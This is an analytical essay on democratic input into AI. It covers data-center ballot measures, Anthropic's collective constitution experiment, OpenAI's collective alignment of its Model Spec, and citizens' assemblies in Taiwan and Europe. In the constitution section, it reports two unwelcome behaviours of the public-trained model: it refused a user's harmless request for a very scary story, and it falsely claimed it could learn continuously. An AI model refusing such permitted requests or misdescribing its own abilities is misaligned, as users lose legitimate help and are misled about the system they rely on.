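A national will is harder to infer from these results. The residents of 100 towns might all want the country to have data centers, but not next door. If each town votes on its own site, every town will refuse and none will be built, although a national vote to build some would pass. The real case is less clear-cut, because part of the opposition in 2026 was to AI itself. In the August survey, 28 percent of people gave environmental reasons, 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, 13 percent distrusted AI or the industry, and 10 percent mentioned utility bills. Cheaper electricity might satisfy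 some of these people, but not others.

The ballot measures also offered different remedies, including bans, temporary pauses, zoning rules and financial guarantees. Americans who agree that something should change may have no settled ranking of these remedies, just as the city's residents had no settled ranking of the ways to keep poorer tenants. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills heard voters complain less about anything specific AI was doing than about a world slipping out of their control, which is a real grievance but doesn't imply any particular law.

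Anyone who trusts majorities to judge well should be careful about treating 40 results as independent judgments. Nine Ohio communities voted on measures modelled on one campaign group's proposal, and many voters had probably heard the same claims about electricity and water. Deliberative democrats would want residents to test those claims, along with the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's claim that data centers supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025. A local campaign gives people a reason to learn about the issue, but no one is required to give them balanced information.

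Riker's followers could accept all these doubts and still be pleased with the election. In July, 42 percent of registered voters told Pew Research Center (2026) that they saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, while 22 percent saw it as a vote for him. Democrats then won, although just over half of voters viewed them unfavourably, according to an exit poll analysis published by CBS News (2026). It looks more like voters were removing one party than approving the other's programme.

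### Whether the elections corrected the gap

The elections corrected part of this drift by bringing local policy into line with what most voters wanted in places where a binding ban passed. But Ohio data centers that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and more than 200 projects in the state are planned or under way. Companies may also move future projects to other states, as Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes.

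The new governors still have to act. Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium in Texas, and Amy Acton proposed a conditional one in Ohio. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but Trump remains president. Days after the vote, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers abroad, according to Talking Points Memo. At the end of November, the gap had narrowed in many towns but hardly at all in federal policy.

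The case is evidence that American voters still have power over AI policy. Abbott had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, then announced a pause on permits as opposition grew, and lost the election anyway. Politicians who no longer needed the public would have had no reason to change their minds. But the midterms don't test Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that voters will lose power once governments can manage without their work, because in 2026 the American government still needed that work.

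### The objection from private choice

Even a clear and lasting majority doesn't always have the right to get its way. Masley imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslim residents want to buy land for a mosque, and they will probably lose the vote. Most people would think that outcome unjust, even though it is what the majority wanted.

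Masley similarly argues that when opponents of AI say nobody asked for data centers, they don't count the wishes of the roughly one in four Americans who say they use chatbots every day. He also argues that a product doesn't need majority approval before anyone may use it, and that many things most people dislike are legal.

This is a strong argument against letting a majority ban chatbots only because it finds them distasteful. It is weaker for a large data center, which shares an electricity grid and water supply with its neighbours. Masley replies that, as far as he can tell, data centers burden their neighbours no more than other normal industries do. If he is right, towns should apply the same rules to both; otherwise, the neighbours have a complaint that the Catholics in his example do not.

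According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so a very large factory would need approval too. Piqua, also in Ohio, banned data centers specifically. Grove City's rule is easier to defend to someone who uses a chatbot, because it depends on what a project takes from the community, not on what people do with it. Also, most people who use a data center can't vote on it locally because they live elsewhere.

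The objection applies much less to a government's own use of AI. A person who dislikes chatbots can avoid them, but a tenant who needs housing support has to deal with whatever system the benefits office has installed. She and her fellow citizens pay for that system and live under its decisions, so they have a claim to control it that they don't have over a neighbour's chatbot.

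## Writing an AI model's principles from public input

Residents can vote on how their benefits office uses AI, but they rarely have a say in the rules the developer sets for the model. Two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked members of the public to help shape such rules. Each had to choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers, so their projects show what writing down a popular will involves.

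The first was a 2023 research experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they produced a *collective constitution*, a written list of principles for an AI model drawn from public input.

### How Polis finds statements that different groups support

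The researchers gathered the input through Polis, an open-source website that governments and others use to find out what large groups of people think. Participants see short statements one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on, but they don't discuss the statements with one another.

The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into opinion groups. It then looks for statements that all the groups tend to support, scoring each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If everyone in the first group agrees but only 10 percent of the second do, the score is 0.1, however large the first group is.

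The experiment's scoring is stricter than majority rule, because a minority group can keep out a statement that most participants want. Huang and colleagues chose this scoring partly to guard against a tyranny of the majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the experiment as involving a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

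A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't match for race. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced a lot of spam. In March 2023, 42 percent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, so the filter probably excluded a large part of the public. Some of those people may still have to deal with AI when they claim benefits.

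The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to report anything. That is true, but excluding such statements meant that participants couldn't use the process to ask for a different kind of system.

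Polis found two opinion groups. (Their reported sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 92 more than the reported number of participants.) The median statement scored 0.70, so agreement was generally high. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 because a constitution of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training, not because participants had agreed on that number.

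Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging also affected how much each idea counted, because repeating an idea gives it more weight in training. Anthropic's constitution, for example, used the word "harmless" six times. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public version because many participants had probably submitted them without seeing that someone else already had. That is a sensible reason, but merging also discards any evidence that people repeated an idea because they cared about it.

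The resulting list had 75 principles, and about half its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about avoiding medical advice or being suitable for children.

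### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained one model on each constitution using *constitutional AI*. In this technique, a model writes pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI system judges which answer better fits a written principle. Developers then train the model on these judgements in place of some human ratings. The researchers otherwise trained both models the same way, so the constitutions should account for any differences between them.

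| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | Less biased on all nine dimensions | More biased on all nine |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher |

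People who compared the two models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Neither model leaned more liberal or conservative than the other. But the one trained on the public's principles matched every political group's opinions less closely, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their views, and a survey of their political opinions wouldn't have revealed this.

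The public's model was also more willing to answer questions that evidence can settle. It explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model said it had no view. Some principles had less welcome effects. Participants had agreed that an AI should be as little "scary" as possible, so the model refused a user's request for a very scary story. They had also agreed that it should show signs of learning from its mistakes. When someone asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously. That was misleading for a model of this kind and hard to reconcile with the principles about honesty.

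Huang and colleagues accept that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that examples or discussion might have helped. Someone who voted for "least scary", for instance, may have wanted to rule out threats but not ghost stories. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Deliberative democrats would say this skipped the most important part of the process, in which people find out what they would give up, and for what.

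It is also unclear how closely the model followed its constitution, because the researchers had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. A city that wrote a constitution for its own chatbot would need to publish the principles and also check whether the chatbot's answers follow them.

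The experiment gives populists some encouragement. On the median statement, opinion was about as lopsided as a seven-to-one vote with nobody passing. But statements such as "The AI should be fair" are easy to agree with. Two of the conflicting statements were that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution left the question open. Much like Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering, it recorded only what participants agreed on.

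### How another rule could have changed the text

Suppose the invented city asks 1,000 residents to write principles for its planning chatbot. Polis finds a group of 600 and a group of 400 (mostly tenants), and there is room for one more principle:

| The chatbot should... | Larger group | Smaller group | All residents | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep its answers short | 97% | 72% | 87% | 0.70 |
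| say when it is unsure | 85% | 87% | 86% | 0.74 |
| say who would have to move | 45% | 95% | 65% | 0.43 |

If the city counts everyone's votes together, it adds the principle about short answers. If it uses the Polis score, it adds the one about being unsure. It could also let each group choose principles in proportion to its size, so the smaller group would choose 40 percent of them. If that group chooses the last one, the chatbot has to tell residents who would have to move. All three principles have majority support, and all three rules are reasonable.

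The way the software divides people into groups can matter as much as the rule. Suppose it puts 100 members of the larger group, who are unlike the rest, in their own group. Only 20 of them want the chatbot to say when it is unsure, compared with 490 of the other 500. Multiplying the three groups' shares reduces that principle's score to 0.17. If 97 percent of both parts of the old group support short answers, that principle's score falls only to 0.68, so it now wins even though nobody has changed their vote.

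Huang and colleagues used Polis's standard method for finding groups, so there is no reason to suspect they drew the groups to get a particular result. They also published their data and code, so others can try different rules. But they had to choose some rule, and Riker would say the constitution was partly a product of that choice. Huang and colleagues say they don't want to claim that the input represents the will of the American public. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo about the same research, more boldly describes the method as a way to bring "democratic processes" into AI development.

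Anthropic kept control of its commercial models. When it released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle, on respect for disability rights, from this research with the 1,002 participants.

### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI asked the public about its models' answers instead of principles. Its *Model Spec* is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the document, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August 2025, the company reported on a larger effort to compare the document with public opinion.

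OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

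OpenAI then had a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree about half the time, so 80 percent is good agreement but far from complete. Participants and the ranker differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

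The figure may also overstate how well the document itself matches public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Where a rule was vague, the ranker may have relied on what it had learned about people's preferences. A different model using the same text might have produced a lower figure.

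OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted the model to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the responses of millions of people.

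The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, which adopted some, postponed some and refused others:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Allow political content written for a broad audience | Adopted |
| Allow erotica for adults | Postponed |
| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused |

These outcomes come from summaries by two AI websites, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

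The refusal is the hardest case for a populist. Participants were judging one answer at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless. OpenAI worried that campaigns could produce such messages on a huge scale. Its worry is reasonable, since AI could then change the opinions that a later survey would measure. But OpenAI weighed this argument itself, without giving participants the chance to consider it and change their minds.

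OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. It acknowledges this and says a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. A second round, in which participants saw the proposed wording and the company's objections, would have partly addressed both problems.

### Other decisions the public could make

Both projects concerned the principles that guide a finished model's answers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, published in May 2026, argues that collective choices arise at every stage of a system's development. The examples here apply its list of stages to the city's benefits system:

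| Stage | A choice for residents |
|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Should the office use AI for this at all, and how accurate must it be? |
| Collecting data | Whose records may the developers use? |
| Labelling data | What counts as a mistake in a claim? |
| Choosing the type of model | Is a slightly less accurate system worth having if staff can explain it? |
| Setting the training goal | Is it worse to pay the wrong person or to stop the right person's payment? |
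| Fine-tuning | Which principles should guide its answers? |
| Evaluating it | Has it met the conditions for its use? |
| Running it | Which sources may it consult? |

For the tenant who lost her support, the training goal probably matters more than any principle about being friendly or fair. If developers treat stopping a correct payment and making an incorrect one as equally bad, the system may stop many correct payments as long as it prevents slightly more incorrect ones. The paper accepts that some choices are too technical for most people, who might need expert advice, a deliberative council or organisations to represent them. But it warns that developers can use technical requirements as an excuse to ignore the public.

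The paper criticises the 2023 experiment for providing no formal guarantees. It recommends treating the choice of a constitution as a *multi-winner election*, in which voters choose a set of principles instead of a single winner. Researchers already know which rules for such elections protect sizeable minorities, and the proportional rule in the planning example is one of them. It would give tenants some influence over the text, but it is more likely than the Polis score to produce principles that contradict one another.

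It also suggests testing whether public input improves a system by comparing its answers with those it would have given without the input. If most of the people consulted prefer the answers given without it, something has gone wrong. Anthropic's experiment came close to this test, but separately recruited paid raters compared its two models. Nobody reported whether the 1,002 participants preferred the model built on their own principles.

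### Whether these methods are democratic

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current proposals for democratic alignment all use procedures that aren't really democratic. According to Steingrüber and Baum, Schuster and Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI. In each, people supply material for training a model, which doesn't amount to governing.

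Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses the technical problem of making a system follow a set of values with the normative problem of deciding which values it should follow. The three methods solve the technical problem. Training would work the same way whether the constitution was written by philosophers or chosen by everyone affected. Whether a constitution is democratic depends on how people chose it. A bowling tournament would not be a democratic way to choose, but voting, drawing lots and deliberation could be.

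They are right that constitutional AI is neither democratic nor undemocratic in itself. But choosing values and training a model to follow them are harder to separate in practice. In 2023, the moderators removed statements that the technique couldn't carry out, and the researchers set the length of the constitution partly to suit the training process, so the technical method limited what the public could choose. The reply also doesn't answer the whole charge, because the experiment involved both tasks. Critics can still object that the company chose the participants, the voting rule and what to do with the result.

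In one version of the mixed approach that Steingrüber and Baum favour, the public identifies what matters and experts add to the list or veto parts of it. OpenAI's project resembled this, except that the company's own reviewers held the veto. These reviewers had a commercial interest in some of the answers, which is a good reason to give at least part of the veto power to someone else.

### Who has the final say in 2026

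No major AI company appears to have given the public a binding say in its model's constitution. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's staff wrote it with comments from outside experts, and it doesn't provide for a public vote or veto. If the people Claude answers to disagree about safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes.

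OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but OpenAI still decides which proposals to adopt. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Nobody can override the fundamental rules at the top, according to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, an encyclopedia article. OpenAI said in its 2025 report that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, so the public has the least influence over those rules.

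Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification available for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, so the public had no detailed text to influence. A published constitution is better than this even if the public can't change it, because people can object to specific rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a similar point when it compares written principles with the opaque choices of paid raters.

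Divya Siddarth runs the Collective Intelligence Project and helped to lead the 2023 experiment. In *AI + Democracy*, a talk published in December 2025, she says democracy has three jobs: reconciling people's values, gathering information and limiting concentrated power. Public input can help with the first two. For example, her organisation has consulted people in 70 countries about relationships between humans and AI, and found such large differences that she thinks different places may need different policies. But public input does little to limit power, she says, because the people who give it often have no leverage and the organisations that ask for it do so voluntarily.

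The participants in both projects could express preferences but could not remove the people who decided what to do with those preferences, a limit Riker's followers would find familiar. The city's residents can at least vote out the council, and the council can set conditions when it buys software. It could ask a supplier to publish its model's principles, give notice before changing them and let the city cancel the contract if the council rejects the changes. One city might be too small a customer to get these terms, but a national government buying for every benefits office would have a better chance.

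## Whether citizens' assemblies on AI bind anyone

A council could ask residents what conditions to set for its AI supplier. Suppose the invented city draws 100 people by lot to discuss its planning chatbot, and after three weekends they recommend that the chatbot always tell residents who would have to move out for a new building. The council is free to refuse, so the residents are advising it, not governing it. They have no effect if the council ignores them, and if it agrees, they have influenced a decision that was still the council's to make.

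Governments and companies have held several *alignment assemblies*, public processes that ask citizens how AI should behave or who should control it. Most resemble the city's panel.

### How much power a process holds

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) grade such processes by how much decision-making power a government or company has handed over. They took the idea from the scale for self-driving cars, on which control passes in stages from the driver to the software. The table applies their six *democracy levels* to the rules for the city's chatbot.

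| Level | Who decides the rules |
|---|---|
| 0: Unilateral | The council writes them alone |
| 1: Inform | Residents make recommendations, and the council does what it likes with them |
| 2: Specify | Residents write rules that take effect unless the council amends or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed in advance |
| 3: Bind | Residents' rules take effect, and the council has no veto unless they are unlawful, unworkable or off the subject |
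| 4: Initiate | The council must also call a panel whenever a set event occurs, such as a change of model |
| 5: Metagovernance | Residents' bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters because the council can no longer defeat a recommendation by doing nothing. It has to use its veto, which gives residents a specific act to object to.

Giving an assembly more power isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a government could bind itself to a badly made decision, and they assess the quality of a process separately from its power, asking, for example, whether the participants resemble the public, understand the issue and can resist manipulation. Lafont's objection to letting mini-publics decide for everyone also grows stronger as their power increases.

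The levels don't measure how much a decision matters, either. A panel with the final say over the chatbot's name would be at level 3, while a panel at level 1 might persuade the council to scrap the chatbot.

### Taiwan's assembly and the law that followed

Supporters of alignment assemblies often cite one that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held online on 23 March 2024. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, said that its "sign of public will convinced the parliament" to pass a law against fraudulent advertisements. Many of the advertisements used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to promote fake investments.

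Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs chose the assembly's topic, how large online platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. According to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, it texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, just under 1 percent. On the day, 447 people met in 44 small groups and questioned experts. The assembly used the deliberative poll method, with help from Stanford University and a Taiwanese university.

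The organisers matched participants to the population by age, gender and region, but 88 percent had a college education. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about half.

Participants rated a series of proposals before and after the discussion:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
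| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms that misuse AI should pay large fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Systems that break the standards should be suspended until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

At least 71 percent must have agreed with both of the first two proposals. The assembly's first question was whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision, and the ministry could have cited these figures to support either. The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is more informative, because it shows that many people changed their minds after hearing the arguments. Trust in the ministry rose from 59 to 68 percent before the ministry had acted on anything participants said.

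On 17 April, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI provisionally agreed to submit language models to the ministry's evaluation centre (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*). The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024), and the legislature passed the law in July.

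The law is fairly strict. As Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains, platforms must verify who buys and funds advertisements, and advertisements must disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person. Platforms must remove a suspected fraud within 24 hours of learning of it, or they may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. The government can also restrict a platform's traffic for serious violations. In May 2025, it fined Meta about $34,000 for two advertisements that didn't show who had placed and paid for them.

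These measures resemble ideas that Tang attributes to particular groups at the assembly. One group wanted platforms to label every advertisement "probably scam" unless someone had signed it digitally, another wanted platforms to cover victims' losses, and a third wanted to slow the connections of platforms that ignored the rules. But none of the proposals for which the ministry published ratings dealt with advertisements or compensation for fraud. The groups may well have discussed these ideas, but the published figures don't show how many participants supported them.

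The government was also working on the law before the assembly met. The day before, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Ministry of the Interior was drafting an anti-fraud bill and planned to submit it in late April. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs later said it had consulted the platforms several times during the drafting. The ministry's report on the assembly claims only that the results correspond to the draft law and that officials can use participants' opinions as references.

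The assembly could still have strengthened the bill or made it easier to pass. Comparing the draft of 22 March with the Cabinet's version of 9 May would help show which clauses changed, though other people were lobbying at the same time. On the evidence so far, the assembly was at level 1 and probably had some influence, but Tang's account overstates its power.

Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the American government security institute DKI APCSS, credits an automated detection tool with helping to cut scam advertisements from 77,000 a week to below 900, so the fall had more than one cause. Even if the law had caused the entire fall, that would show that the policy was good, which matters to epistemic democrats, but not that citizens had the authority to make it.

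### Meta's forums and the European panel

Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The forum asked participants how AI chatbots should develop. According to Nora Sulots of Stanford, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked for Meta, put Meta's forums at level 1 because they only inform the company's policies and product decisions. At that level, the company chooses the question, decides what to do with the answers, and is not obliged to hold another forum.

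Meta has given more power to its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that makes binding rulings on whether individual posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues place these rulings at level 4, but the board's advice on broader policy at level 1. The board was never meant to represent the public, and the representative group that Meta consulted can't bind the company. Meta has shown that it can accept outside rulings, which is some evidence that companies withhold power from the public because they don't want to share it.

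The European Commission's panel on democratic resilience gave its members more control over what they discussed. The Commission set the theme to follow up its November 2025 plan, the European Democracy Shield, as its *How can we strengthen democracy today?* explains. But members chose the main problems to work on at the first session in September 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *150 граждани от ЕС обсъдиха в Брюксел как да бъде укрепена демокрацията*.

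About 150 people from all 27 member states took part in the panel. According to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*, recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places, and the organisers then drew the members by lot from those who were interested. After three sessions, the panel delivered 23 recommendations in November. The Brussels Times reports that they cover civic education, transparency in political decisions, information and technology, and social cohesion. AI was one of many topics and came up alongside reliable information and safer online spaces.

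The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* points out that delivering them doesn't mean the EU will adopt new rules. The Commission used much the same language in May, when an earlier panel's 20 recommendations on emergencies were due to feed into an existing strategy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens’ panel calls for door-to-door crisis guidance, inclusivity reforms*.

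It is too early to judge the panel's influence. The Commission plans to tell citizens in 2027 which policies their contributions informed, but that list could leave out every recommendation that led to nothing. Publishing all 23 recommendations, with a decision and a reason for each, would be more useful. The panel would still be at level 1, but citizens could see when the Commission had rejected its advice and ask their representatives why.

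### Fifty uses of AI in public participation

Governments also use AI to run consultations on other subjects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries and found nine kinds of use, including transcription, moderation and simulation (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). The most widespread were chatbots, automatic translation and tools that find patterns in large numbers of comments.

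In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a consultation in 2024. In Finland, the public innovation agency Sitra used Polis to consult more than 18,000 people. The review also warns of biased data, people who can't use digital services, and dependence on software that only its manufacturer can inspect.

The cases show that AI can save time in consultations and help more people take part. Wider participation matters for legitimacy because a resident who can't read the consultation in her own language has less chance to be heard. But neither the time saved in Cambridge nor the turnout in Finland shows that participants had power over the decision, since a council could read every response in half the time and still carry on with its original plan.

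A collection of cases can't show how often such projects succeed unless someone chose the cases to be typical. To judge legitimacy, a researcher would need to know who set each question, what the government had promised to do with the answers, and what it did with them. Comparing consultations that used AI with similar ones that didn't would also help.

### A citizens' council with a federal budget behind it

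A government could give an assembly more power by letting it decide what the government may buy. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposed in June that randomly selected Americans should choose constitutions for AI models. Unlike the public in Anthropic's experiment with a collective constitution, they would choose between finished documents. His People's AI Constitution Council would work like this:

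1. **Selection.** A lottery picks a representative group of 100 people for two-year terms.
2. **Training.** They spend three months learning about AI and model constitutions. Experts from government and industry prepare the materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would probably help to check them.
3. **Submissions.** AI companies and research organisations propose constitutions. Members of the public can propose one if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
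4. **Testing.** CAISI looks for missing parts and serious risks, and evaluates how models trained on each constitution perform. It has no vote.
5. **Choice.** The citizens select three constitutions.
6. **Purchasing.** To win federal contracts, a company must supply a model that follows one of the three.
7. **Review.** The choices last two years. If AI advances so far that a constitution no longer works, CAISI can recall the citizens early and suggest amendments. The next group can keep, amend or replace all three.

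This would be at about level 3 on Ovadya's scale because officials couldn't veto the choice, with an element of level 4 because a new group would take over every two years. The rules would bind the government as a buyer. Companies could avoid them by giving up federal work, though Frazier expects few to do so.

The company would also choose which of the three constitutions to use, and would probably pick the one that restricted it least. The citizens would therefore have to make sure they could accept even the weakest one. A group of 60 could choose all three constitutions unless the voting rule is proportional.

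### Weak points in the plan

Citizens who can only choose between finished documents may not be offered one they want. If every submission allows a benefits system to reject claims without giving reasons, the citizens can't require reasons. Frazier's plan partly addresses this by letting the public submit constitutions, but these need 100,000 signatures, which are easier for a national campaign to collect than for tenants who have just lost their support.

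A group also has good reason not to write a constitution from scratch. In Anthropic's experiment, participants approved principles one at a time, and nobody had to make them fit together. A group choosing between whole constitutions can judge how models trained on each one behave. Later groups could also amend the text, which would give them some power to draft. The first group should have the same power, along with the right to reject every submission and ask for new ones.

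Another worry is that experts would shape the choice without voting. Industry specialists would help teach citizens about rules for the industry's own products, and CAISI would decide which risks to test for and when to recall the group. In Taiwan's assembly, support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants read a handbook and listened to experts. The figures alone aren't enough to tell whether participants learned about a real drawback or the materials made disclosure look worse than it is.

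Frazier could reply, correctly, that juries also depend on experts and that people with no expert help would be easier to mislead. But in a trial, each side can call its own witnesses. The citizens should be able to do the same, and critics of the AI companies should check the training materials before anyone uses them. If any 20 members could reconvene the group, CAISI would no longer control when the citizens reconsidered a constitution.

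The hardest problem is that people in other countries use American models. An assembly of a hundred Americans could influence how a chatbot answers a student in Nairobi who had no chance of being selected for it. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that because the power to shape AI lies at the global level, a global citizens' assembly should discuss it. They describe a permanent assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, that planned to begin work on AI in early 2026.

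In Frazier's defence, American companies already make these choices for the student in Nairobi, and his plan would give her no less say than she has now. It would cover only models sold to the federal government, and companies could still train others to different standards. But Frazier also hopes that businesses and charities will prefer models that meet the federal standard. That would extend the citizens' influence beyond government, and as that influence spread, it would become harder to say that the choice is only America's.

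A global assembly would represent the student better but could not withhold contracts. Patel and Wilson themselves observe that few citizen deliberations on AI have had a strategy for dealing with power. It would be more practical for other governments to set up similar bodies for their own purchases, giving companies a reason to offer models that follow different constitutions. Governments with small budgets could buy together.
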